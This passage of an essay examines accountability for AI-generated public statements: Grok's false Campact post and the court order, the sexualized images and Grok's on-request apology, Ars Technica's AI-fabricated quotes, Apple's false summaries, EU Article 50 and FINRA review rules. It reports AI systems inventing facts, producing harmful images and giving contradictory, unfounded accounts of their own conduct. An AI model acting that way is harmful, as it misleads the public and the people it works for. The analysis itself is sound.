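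Still, this was a better explanation than most companies give. It also suggests a form of pre-publication control, since someone could have tried the updated system on a few hundred unpleasant threads before releasing it. xAI said that it noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and immediately began investigating. The sixteen hours that began at 11 p.m. ended at 3 p.m., so the account kept posting for at least three hours after xAI noticed the replies. The company could have paused the account before looking for the cause.

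The notice had no signature. The blogger Willison (2025) credited a passage from it to "@grok, presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler", while Maginative wrote that the posts "appear to be an official statement from xAI". They almost certainly were, because a chatbot would not normally know when engineers had updated its code or what experiments they had run. But the model was soon discussing the same events from the same account. When a user complained about the repair, it replied, "Nah, we fixed a bug", producing the word "we" because it fitted the sentence, whereas the notice had used it to mean people at xAI.

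### September 2025: the Campact order

On August 6, 2025, @grok answered a German user with a list of organizations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. One was Campact, an association that runs political campaigns. The post attributed a large share of Campact's money to the federal government, citing the news program Tagesschau and parliamentary reports. In fact, private donations fund Campact, as Heise's *LG Hamburg* explains. The association asked the Hamburg Regional Court for an injunction.

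In a three-page order of September 23, LG Hamburg (2025), case 324 O 461/25, the court barred xAI from spreading the claim and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judges decided without a hearing, partly because the post was still online almost seven weeks after it appeared. Because the claim could damage Campact's reputation, xAI had to show that it was true. The company had an opportunity to respond but submitted nothing on whether the claim was true.

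The court explained in two sentences why the post counted as xAI's. xAI was responsible for the AI's statements on the account because it operated the account, and it had "in any case" adopted them by presenting them there. Under German press law, people adopt someone else's claim when they pass it on in a way that makes it look like their own. A newspaper may do this if it prints a politician's accusation as fact.

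Adoption is a slightly odd fit, because xAI had not passed on another person's claim. The words "in any case" probably mean that the judges saw no need to decide whether a model's output is its operator's own statement from the start. xAI was liable either way, whether as the speaker or because it had adopted the statement.

xAI might have objected that nobody can adopt a statement they have never seen. But German courts look at how a statement appears to an average reader, who cannot tell what anyone at the company has seen. xAI had also chosen to run a public account on which a model could post unread, much as Aesthetify had chosen to put its chatbot online.

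The court saw no reason to think that users would take the account's statements less seriously because an AI had written them. Grok's own posts described its answers as based on facts, which would lead users to give them particular weight. X's help page warns that Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information", but few people consult a help page before reading a reply.

Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* notes that the court could apply the traditional rules for published statements. The order carries limited weight because it is preliminary and the judges heard no counterarguments from xAI. Heise pointed out that xAI could still challenge it and that only a judgment in the main proceedings could set a precedent.

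Heise also tried the chatbot after the order. When asked whether taxes fund Campact, Grok correctly answered that they do not. When asked about the injunction, it confirmed that there was one and added, "I respect applicable law and adjust my responses accordingly". xAI itself had told the court nothing about the claim. Grok's statement would have been worthless as an undertaking of the kind Aesthetify refused to sign, because nobody at xAI had promised anything.

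### January 2026: an apology on request

In late December 2025, X users began tagging @grok under photographs of women and asking it to undress them. The account posted the resulting pictures in its replies. The New York Times (2026) reported that Grok generated more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in an earlier nine-day period. The nonprofit AI Forensics examined 20,000 of Grok's images from the turn of the year and found that 2% showed a person who appeared to be 18 or younger (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*).

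One image, from December 28, showed two young girls in sexualized clothing. A user asked Grok for "a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* reproduces the resulting letter, addressed to "Dear Community". It expressed deep regret, called the image "a failure in safeguards" and said that xAI was reviewing the matter. When another user requested a defiant non-apology, the account told the same community that "it's just pixels" and suggested that people who couldn't handle innovation log off. Other users had Grok rewrite the apology in the voice of the clownish Star Wars character Jar Jar Binks.

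News outlets reported the remorseful version. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collects examples, including Newsweek's headline that Grok "Apologizes" and a CNBC report that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the problem. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* went further and attributed the admission to the company. By contrast, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) separately reported that xAI's representatives had not responded and that the chatbot had generated a post. Reuters later changed its headline, according to Techdirt.

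Reporters who asked xAI for comment received what Chan describes as an automated response, "Legacy Media Lies". On January 2, Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that the feeds of Grok, xAI, X Safety and Musk contained no official acknowledgement of the problem.

The X Safety account responded the next day that X removes illegal content, permanently suspends the accounts responsible and works with law enforcement. It also repeated Musk's comment that people who make illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as people who upload it. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that the response contained no apology for how Grok worked.

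On January 8, X limited image creation to paying users. On January 14, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), the company announced technical measures to stop the account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. When Reuters sent xAI detailed questions, it still received the reply "Legacy Media Lies".

*Grok Lawsuit Alleges xAI has Intentionally Capitalized on Sexually Explicit, Non-Consensual AI* reports that the plaintiffs in a class action over the images allege that xAI has never taken responsibility or admitted any mistake. An admission would have helped them greatly, but they evidently did not think the letter was one.

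### Who answers for the images

Whether a company is responsible for harm does not depend on what anyone there knew or felt about a particular post. In March 2026, an Amsterdam court banned Grok from generating and distributing nonconsensual nude images and child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. PPC Land (2026) reports that three companies, including xAI, face fines of €100,000 for each day they fail to comply, up to €10 million each.

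American states have since sued as well. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes lawsuits that Virginia and Oregon filed on November 23, and *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026) reports another on December 1. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

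The people who requested these images share the blame, and some may have committed crimes. But Musk's comparison with uploading is incomplete, because an uploader brings a finished picture to X, whereas here the company's model made the picture and its account published it.

The fact that a user steered the system is a good defense against that user's complaint but a poor one against anyone else's. The DPD customer had asked for the rude poem, but the women in the photographs had not asked for anything.

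### Why the apology was not xAI's

Whether a post can speak for the company's state of mind is a question of evidence. Let *A* be the appearance of an apology and *R* the possibility that xAI regrets the images. By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees the apology should update the odds of regret like this:

P(*R* | *A*) / P(not *R* | *A*) = P(*R*) / P(not *R*) × P(*A* | *R*) / P(*A* | not *R*)

The last fraction is the probability of the apology if xAI regretted the images, divided by its probability if xAI did not. The model generated the apology from the system prompt, the thread, the user's request and anything it had looked up. Unless something in that material reflected xAI's regret, the same request would have produced a similar apology either way. In that case the fraction is 1, and a reader who thought there was a 30% chance that xAI felt regret should still think so.

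A statement from a responsible manager is different. Suppose the manager has a 60% chance of publishing one if the company regrets the images, and a 5% chance if it doesn't (again, the numbers are invented). The fraction is 12, and the same reader should now be about 84% confident. The manager may be insincere, but a false statement could get the manager fired or the company sued.

The account's explanations sometimes have a traceable source. When @grok blamed "deprecated code" in July, its explanation matched xAI's, presumably because xAI's notice was already public and the model could draw on it. In that case the notice was the real evidence, and readers could consult it directly.

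Without such a notice, explanations tend to vary. X briefly suspended the account in August 2025, and Gizmodo (2025) counted at least three contradictory reasons that Grok gave users. One, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*, was that it had posted an accusation of genocide against Israel and the United States. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He was surely right about what Grok knew, and the same applies to the January apology.

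Lawyers long ago made a similar distinction for human employees. If a company's driver caused a crash, the company had to pay, but many American courts refused to treat the driver's remarks at the roadside as the company's admission, because it had hired him only to drive. Since 1975, the federal rules of evidence have generally let courts hear what employees say about their own work, partly because employees tend to know their jobs and seldom make up things that hurt their employer. Neither is true of a chatbot, which has no first-hand knowledge of decisions at xAI and can produce a confession as easily as it can imitate a fictional character.

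*Grok Can't Apologize* warns that when headlines credit the chatbot with an apology, Musk and his executives no longer have to give one. It considers this a greater danger than letting xAI disown an embarrassing admission. If readers disregard the letter, xAI still has to answer for the images and still has not apologized for them.

SpaceXSI's current *Terms of Service* (2026) state that output may be incorrect or offensive and "does not represent SpaceXSI's views". That is fair, and KitchenAid said much the same about its tweet, but KitchenAid then took responsibility for it. SpaceXSI's terms go too far by making users responsible for the output. They do not apply to Grok on X, which has separate terms, and in any case Campact had never agreed to them.

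### Separate accounts and a named person

xAI had some part in the confusion over the apology. In July 2025, it had used @grok to publish a real one, which is the sort of conduct that creates apparent authority. Six months later, reporters found another apology on the same account. They should have read the request it was answering, but they had some reason to think that @grok could speak for the company.

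The simplest remedy is for the model and the company to post from separate accounts, with the model having no access to the company's. Labels on individual posts would help less, because people share screenshots without them, and if staff forgot a label even once, readers would again doubt who wrote a post. With separate accounts, a correction might not reach the people who saw the error, since many of @grok's readers may not follow xAI. But @grok could repost the company's notice with the company's name still attached.

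xAI could also have the model decline to apologize on its behalf. Apologies, explanations of outages and promises of repairs are a fairly small group of statements, like the promises of money in Liang's case. The model could reply that it does not speak for the company and link to the latest official statement. Determined users would get around this, but it would probably have stopped a plain request like the one in January.

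A separate account is of little use if the company leaves it silent. X's Safety account already existed in January, but it posted nothing about the images for nearly a week. Gizmodo reported that people turned to Grok for explanations because xAI was saying so little. Readers also need a named person who answers for the system, knows what happened and can order changes. Soledad filled this role for KitchenAid, and Truell did for Cursor. xAI's July notice explained the faulty instructions, but nobody had signed it, so reporters did not know whom to ask why Grok's account had stayed online into the afternoon.

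## Newsrooms and the European rule on editorial responsibility

When Grok's account posted something false, nobody at xAI had read it first. News organizations usually have editors as well as writers, but both can miss AI errors. On February 13, 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about an AI agent that had written a blog post attacking a programmer, Scott Shambaugh. The article included quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written.

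### The invented quotations at Ars Technica

By February 15, Ars Technica had replaced the article with an *Editor's Note* (2026) by its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher. He acknowledged that an AI tool had made up the quotations attributed to the source, called this a serious failure of the site's standards, and said that a review of recent work had found no further problems.

According to Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, Benj Edwards, a senior AI reporter who co-wrote the article, said he was working from bed with a fever and had used an experimental tool to "extract relevant verbatim source material". The tool was based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) also mentions ChatGPT. The error therefore seems to have entered while Edwards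 was gathering material, before an editor had anything to read.

A language model asked to extract verbatim quotations can get them wrong, because it generates them token by token rather than copying them, and a smooth paraphrase can be nearly as probable as the original sentence. Nobody can tell by looking whether the words inside quotation marks are a paraphrase. The BBC tested four AI assistants for *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants* (2025) and found that 13% of the quotations they attributed to its articles differed from the original or did not appear in them. Newer models probably do better, but a reporter still has to check quotations against the source.

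Edwards or an editor should have caught the error by checking the quotations against Shambaugh's blog. The blog was public, and searching the page for a few words of each quotation takes a minute or two. Asking Shambaugh might also have worked, but Techdirt quotes him as saying that Ars Technica was not among the outlets that had contacted him.

Ars Technica had a written AI policy that required clear labels on AI-generated material, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. The requirement helped little here because Edwards apparently believed the sentences were Shambaugh's and so saw nothing to label.

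Fisher apologized for the article, and Futurism later reported that the site had dismissed Edwards. Checking quotations is a basic part of a reporter's job, so it was reasonable for the site to hold Edwards accountable for them. But reporters sometimes work while ill or tired, and Edwards had a fever. Fisher did not say in the note whether anyone else was supposed to compare the quotations with the blog. If not, the site was relying on Edwards alone to check them.

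### A false headline beside the BBC's logo

Ars Technica chose to publish its article, but nobody at the BBC had written or approved the false headline that iPhones displayed under the BBC's name in December 2024. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that includes short summaries of app notifications, generated it. According to the headline, Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. He was alive and in custody. Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors* reports that the false text appeared alongside the BBC's logo.

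Willison (2024) describes a similar mistake, in which a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, became "Netanyahu arrested". Headlines are hard to shorten because they have few spare words, and dropping "warrant" made this one false.

Willison concluded that it is irresponsible to leave such summaries to a language model without human review. But as he understood it, each phone generated its own summaries, so no editor could have read them all. The practical alternative was to show the BBC's original headline, which a journalist had presumably checked.

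Air Canada and Aesthetify chose to put their chatbots online, but the BBC had no say in Apple's summaries and could not preview, rewrite or remove them. Apple picked the model and decided to show its output beside another organization's logo. Apple therefore owed readers the correction, even if many of them blamed the BBC.

After the BBC complained, Apple first pointed out that the features were still being tested in beta. iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment* quotes Apple's promise of an update to "further clarify" which text came from Apple Intelligence. With that update, readers would have known that Apple's software wrote the headline about Mangione, but they could still have believed he was dead.

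In January 2025, Apple turned off AI summaries for all news and entertainment apps in a test version of its iPhone software, iOS 18.3. For other apps, it put the summaries in italics and added a warning about mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*. Apple brought the news summaries back in September 2025 with iOS 26 as an opt-in feature, with a warning that a summary may change a headline's meaning, but the BBC still cannot see a summary before its readers do.

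### What Article 50 requires

Apple proposed a clearer label, and Willison wanted human review. The European Union's AI Act now lets many publishers of AI-written text choose either a label or human review. Article 50 of the Act sets out several transparency duties, including rules on deepfakes and on hidden marks that let software recognize AI-generated content. Its rules on chatbots and published text matter most for organizations that let AI write in their name.

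The chatbot rule requires providers to design their systems so that people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. Under the Act, a company is a provider if it commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name, so a clinic like Aesthetify might have to comply even though an outside firm made its chatbot.

Providers do not have to tell people they are dealing with an AI system when this is already obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exception to cases where an average user would have almost no doubt, which excludes helpdesk chatbots. Calling the system an "assistant" or mentioning AI in the terms and conditions is not enough. One clear notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings,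 such as health advice and complaints. AI agents must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting.

Under these rules, Sam's emails to Cursor customers in the EU would need a notice that an AI wrote them. Anysphere could leave out the notice if employees properly reviewed the emails and sent them themselves. An employee's ability to step in would not be enough.

The text rule requires deployers to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. They don't have to label it if it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

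Both duties have applied since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that Cooley says entered into force on July 27, postponed neither. It gave companies more time to meet the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but within Article 50 it postponed only the rule on hidden marks, and only for systems already on the market. That extension ended on December 2, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Deployers need not label text they published before August 2, but they must label text they generated before then and published later.

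The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* leaves most enforcement to national authorities. They can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### When a publisher may leave out the label

A deployer first has to work out whether the text rule applies. According to the Commission, a text is published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people could read it. It informs the public if it conveys knowledge, opinions or facts. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, the environment and consumer safety, as well as economic, scientific and cultural developments that people might debate.

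The Commission's examples of text the rule covers include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision and a weather institute's storm warning on social media. The Commission excludes fantasy novels, most product descriptions, and a news summary that a chatbot gives only to the user who asked for it.

By that reasoning, the text rule would probably not cover Apple's false headline, because each summary appeared on one person's phone. If the BBC had put the same AI-written sentence on its website, the sentence would have needed a label or an editor's review. This is strange, since Apple's summaries could mislead just as many people, and the BBC could much more easily have corrected its own website.

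If the rule applies, a deployer can leave out the label only if it meets two conditions. The first is human review or editorial control. Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment deliberately examines the substance of the text and checks the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or similar body can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and does so in practice.

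The words "editorial control" alone could describe an editor-in-chief who can reject any article but reads none. The Commission rules this out by refusing to count cursory approval, grammar corrections or the mere existence of an editorial policy. The condition therefore comes close to requiring approval before publication, although the editor can presumably leave some of the work to colleagues.

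Automated checks do not count as review, however good they are. The Commission's example is an article that a second AI system edits before a person looks over the grammar. Requiring a person to vouch for the text makes sense because two AI systems can make the same mistake. But a simple program that searched Shambaugh's blog for each quotation would have caught Ars Technica's error more reliably than an editor who read the article carefully and thought the quotations sounded right, so publishers should use automated checks as well as human review.

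The publisher also loses the exemption if an AI system makes a substantive change to an article after an editor has approved it. This could easily happen by accident, for example if a website automatically adds a new AI-generated summary to the top of each finished article.

The second condition is that a person or organization holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including its review. Readers must be able to find out easily who that is and how to contact them. The European Media Freedom Act, a separate EU law, defines editorial responsibility as effective control over what a media service publishes, whether or not the controller is legally liable. The Commission treats the two ideas as overlapping but distinct, so companies outside the media can also take editorial responsibility.

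A company can meet this condition by naming itself. Readers then know whom to sue, but the company may still have no one with the time and authority to stop a bad article.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. Independent experts also drew up a voluntary code of practice, which adds practical steps. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media companies that sign the code may rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other deployers have to set up human review and editorial control before publication and name someone to hold editorial responsibility, according to Bristows' *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

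The European Commission (2026) lists 192 signatories to the code's section for deployers, including the airline Lufthansa and the Lithuanian news site Delfi. Signing makes compliance easier to show but does not prove it. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects much to depend on how authorities judge compliance in practice.

Readers cannot see whether anyone has reviewed an unlabelled article, so records of the review will matter. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) predicts that the exemption from labelling will be most useful to organizations that can document who reviewed a text and against which policy. The exemption does not affect other liability. If a reviewed article defames someone, the publisher cannot use the exemption as a defence.

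### A blog post, a news article and a live reply

Suppose a sunscreen company uses AI to write blog posts. A post about this summer's new bottle is advertising and needs no label, but the rule probably applies to a post claiming that one application protects children all day, because that claim is about health. If the marketing manager only improves the style, the company has to label the post. It can omit the label if someone who understands sunscreen checks the claim and the company names itself as responsible for the blog. That person should also notice that the claim is wrong, which would help parents much more than a label.

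The review has to cover the particular text. The owner of the Australian tour company whose blog described a nonexistent hot spring said he normally reviewed posts but had not seen that one. A travel tip may not be a matter of public interest, but if the rule had applied, his habit of reviewing posts would not have exempted that one.

A newspaper that uses AI to draft a report on a hospital closure is in a stronger position because it already has an editor who can reject the article and a publisher who is easy to find. It does not have to label the article as AI-generated if the editor checks the main facts against their sources. If the editor reads only for style because the reporter is usually careful, the newspaper is relying on its reputation, which is not enough under the Commission's guidelines. Ars Technica's article, which appeared before the rule applied, is a good example of a text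 that looked edited although nobody had successfully checked its quotations.

Nobody reads live replies before they go out, so they cannot meet the first condition. This does not matter in a private chat, because an answer to one airline passenger is not a publication. The airline only has to make sure the passenger knows that an AI is replying. Article 50 therefore lets a company answer thousands of customers a day with text that no employee has read.

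Public replies are different. Anyone on X could see Grok's false post about Campact, which made a claim about the campaign group's state funding. If @grok published it today, xAI would probably have to label it. The company could argue that the post informed only the user who had asked, but Grok answers in public threads, where others are meant to read along. The low view counts of many Grok replies would not help xAI's case, because the Commission looks at how many people *could* read a text.

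### How well do reviewers catch AI errors?

The exemption assumes that human review protects readers at least as well as a label would. Experiments give some reason to doubt this. Most were done in medicine, where reviewers know their subject and have strong reasons to be careful.

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-written drafts of replies to patients, after putting errors into four of them. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and they sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. No real patients were involved, so the doctors may have been less careful than usual. But their task was very similar to that of a company employee who approves a chatbot's emails.

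Part of the problem is that reviewers trust the tool. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Expertise helps, which supports the Commission's demand for reviewers who know the subject, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion.

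People may also check less when they trust a tool more. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output. The answers were self-reported, so the survey cannot show that trust caused the difference.

A more accurate AI can make the reviewer's job harder, because people tend to overlook things they rarely find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task somewhat like airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

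Among 1,000 images, the volunteers would miss 35 of 500 tools in the first case and only 3 of 10 in the second. If reviewers of text behave similarly, fewer errors will reach readers as the AI improves, though less of the accuracy of what is published will be due to review. A publisher therefore has no reason here to prefer a worse AI. But an editor who rarely corrects anything cannot easily tell whether the AI has become very accurate or they have stopped looking closely.

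Time pressure makes people miss more in general. For *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues (2015) asked five radiologists to read CT scans at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at the faster speed. The study was small and did not involve AI.

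The effect on trust in AI is less clear. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in images. AI advice improved their estimates overall, but about 7% of the time, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the experts rely more on the wrong advice when it happened.

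What reviewers read also affects how well they catch errors. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people checked factual claims. Those who read ChatGPT's explanations were about as accurate as those who read passages from a search, and they were faster. But when an explanation was wrong, they tended to believe it. Showing people both was no better than showing them only the passages. An editor should therefore open the original source before reading what an AI says about it, and should not ask the AI whether its quotations are real.

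Review is still useful. The doctors caught about a third of the errors, and some texts would be much worse without a reader. But a publisher should not assume that an error is unlikely because an employee clicked "approve". It can test its own review process by occasionally planting errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fictitious weapons into baggage scans. If reviewers catch 8 of 20 planted errors, the publisher knows it needs to give them more time, fewer drafts or better tools. It also needs a reliable way to remove the other 12 before publication.

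## Approval before release: rules for brokers and for Elon Musk

A newspaper editor can check every article, but a company whose chatbot sends thousands of replies a day has to choose which ones a person should read. American stockbrokers have faced a version of this problem for decades. A misleading sentence from a broker can cost someone their savings, but a supervisor who read every email before it went out would have little time for other work. Brokers therefore need approval before sending some messages, and their firms check others afterward. In 2018, Elon Musk accepted a similar arrangement for his tweets about Tesla, the carmaker he runs, but it worked much less well.

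### Three kinds of message

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets. FINRA's main rule on what firms tell the public, *2210. Communications with the Public* (Rule 2210), sorts written messages by audience.

| Category | Who receives it | Approval before use |
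|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | Yes, with some exceptions |
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | No |
| Institutional communication | Only institutional investors | Only if the firm's own procedures require it |

Institutional investors include governments and large pension plans, and nearly everyone else is a retail investor. A qualified supervisor, whom FINRA calls a registered principal, must approve a retail communication before the firm uses it. A letter needs this approval only if it goes to more than 25 retail investors. The cutoff is arbitrary but clear, so brokers and supervisors will rarely argue about it.

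Firms must also supervise messages that nobody approves in advance. They have to train their staff, document the training, and then check whether people follow the procedures. For retail and institutional messages, they must keep a copy, the dates of use, and the name of the supervisor who approved the message. If nobody approved it, the record must name the person who prepared or distributed it. FINRA can spot-check any of a firm's written communications.

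Messages in all three categories must be fair and balanced, and firms may not make false, exaggerated, promissory or misleading claims in any of them. A broker's misleading email to one customer breaks the rule just as a firm's misleading advertisement does, although only the advertisement needed approval.

Nobody can approve an unscripted answer in a live talk or interview, so firms train the speaker and follow up afterwards, much as companies do with their spokespeople. Any script, slides or handouts count as written communications.

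FINRA staff also review some material. For its first year, a new firm must send them, at least 10 business days before use, anything it plans to publish widely. Established firms can usually file their mutual fund advertising up to 10 business days after first use.

### Static and interactive posts

Two exceptions to the approval requirement are relevant to chatbot-like systems. A firm may skip approval for retail messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote its products, such as a neutral comment on the day's market, and for posts in an "online interactive electronic forum". It must still supervise both as it does correspondence.

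The second exception led FINRA to distinguish static from interactive content. Static content, such as a broker's profile page on a social network, stays up for a long time and needs approval. Interactive content, such as a broker's reply to a comment, is part of a real-time conversation and does not need approval, because few people would wait for a supervisor to approve each reply.

But the distinction is a poor guide to how much harm a post can do. Grok's false post about Campact was a reply in a conversation, and it was still online almost seven weeks later. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) acknowledges that the distinction has become less clear. A post that only its author can edit looks static, but it could count as interactive if others can comment on it or share it in real time. The notice adds that an influencer who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest is risky in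 either format.

### Chatbots under a rule for letters

In May 2024, FINRA told firms that they are responsible for everything they send out, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. A chatbot's messages can fall into any of the three categories, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks* concludes that one investor's exchange with a chatbot is probably correspondence. A standard answer that goes to more than 25 retail investors a month is probably a retail communication.

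On this reading, a firm may need approval for an answer that staff wrote in advance, but not for one that a language model writes on the spot. The distinction makes some sense, because an error in a standard answer reaches everyone who asks, but it assumes that individually written replies do not repeat the same error. If a chatbot tells 300 customers about the same nonexistent fee in 300 different wordings, each reply looks like a letter to one person, but the harm is closer to that of a false advertisement. FINRA's published answer does not cover how to count such replies.

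FINRA is clearer about a defense that Air Canada tried. Firms may link to further information, but not to correct a message that is misleading on its face. A broker could not have excused the 90-day answer by pointing out that it linked to the right policy.

More recent guidance focuses on the AI system. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that FINRA's December 2025 annual report was its first to discuss the risks of AI agents. Global Relay's *FINRA 2026 Oversight Report flags GenAI, recordkeeping, and cybersecurity risks* says these risks include agents that act without human approval or beyond the user's authority, and long chains of reasoning that make results hard to trace. The consultancy iason lists possible controls, including limits on what an agent can access and a record of what it does.

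*FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI* (Plyler, 2025) advises firms to test their tools regularly and monitor prompts and outputs. Firms must also keep chatbot outputs as records. Such records would help a company like Cursor find everyone its chatbot has misinformed.

### A proposal to approve less

In its July 2026 notice, FINRA proposed ending the approval requirement for most retail communications. Each firm would instead decide in writing which categories need approval, considering factors such as how complex the product is, who prepared the message, whether it recommends an investment or shows past performance, how the firm distributes it, and what has gone wrong before. For categories that don't need approval, the firm would have to train staff and check afterwards, as it already does for institutional messages. The proposal would also remove the distinction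 between static and interactive posts.

FINRA cites the speed and volume of AI-generated messages as one reason for the proposal. For these messages, a firm could consider the qualifications of the people who supervise or validate the AI tool. The comment period ended on September 11, but FINRA's *Notices* still lists the proposal only as a request for comment, so the approval requirement remains in force.

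The notice also gives some evidence of how well approval works. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms had to file after first use, and found that 10% did not fully comply with the rule. Of another 4,501 that firms had to file before first use, 24% did not fully comply. A qualified supervisor had to approve each communication before the firm filed it. Supervisors still missed thousands of faulty messages, even though they knew the rules, had put their names on record and expected the regulator to read the same text.

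Some of the faults were only technical, and nobody knows how many worse drafts the supervisors stopped. New firms did far worse than others. They submitted 1,295 of the 4,501 advance filings, and 889 of those (69%) failed to comply, making up about four fifths of all failures among advance filings. This is a good argument for checking newcomers more strictly, which FINRA intends to keep doing.

FINRA does not expect the proposal to materially reduce investor protection. It may be right, but these figures cannot show that because they include no comparable messages sent without approval.

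A smaller change to Rule 2210 is already final and takes effect on February 1, 2027. The rule has long prohibited most predictions of investment performance. Almazora (2026) explains in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* that the SEC agreed in October to let firms show projections and target returns if they explain the assumptions and risks, keep records of where the numbers came from, and have procedures to make sure the material suits its intended audience. FINRA said such material should go only to investors with the money and expertise to evaluate it, and generally not to the public.

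The same sentence can therefore be acceptable in an email to a pension fund and forbidden on a public website. A reviewer cannot tell from the text alone whether the sentence is allowed, and neither can a chatbot without information about who is asking.

### Musk's tweets about Tesla

On August 7, 2018, Musk told more than 22 million Twitter followers that he could take Tesla private at $420 a share, well above the market price, and that funding was secured. Tesla's share price rose more than 6% that day. The SEC alleged that he had not discussed specific terms with any potential backer. Judge Lewis Liman recounts these events in a 2022 opinion, which Musk's lawyer Spiro (2022) attached to a *Notice of Appeal*.

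The SEC sued Musk for fraud in September 2018, and they settled within weeks. Musk agreed to pay $20 million, step down as chairman of Tesla's board for at least three years, and not publicly deny the allegations. He also had to follow a new approval procedure at Tesla for any written statement that contained, or reasonably could contain, information "material" to the company or its shareholders. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Tesla had to appoint an experienced securities lawyer to review these statements, according to Jim Hamilton's blog (2019).

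On February 19, 2019, Musk tweeted without asking for approval that Tesla would make "around 500k" cars that year. A few hours later, he posted an approved correction, which said that Tesla would probably be making cars at a rate of 500,000 a year by the end of 2019 but would deliver about 400,000 that year. The SEC asked the court to hold him in contempt. *Elon Musk Hasn’t Had a Single Tesla Tweet Pre-Approved by a Lawyer* (Hull, 2019) reported that the SEC called it "stunning" that Musk had never sought approval for a tweet about the company.

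Musk argued that the tweet was not material, only "celebratory". Liman later wrote that this position "bordered on the risible". Tesla's policy already required approval for forecasts about its business. But the settlement's approval requirement depended on whether a tweet was "material", and Musk made that decision first, so the lawyer could review only what he submitted. *Elon's Tweets* (2019), a post on a site for corporate lawyers, says the original settlement "didn't work out so well in practice".

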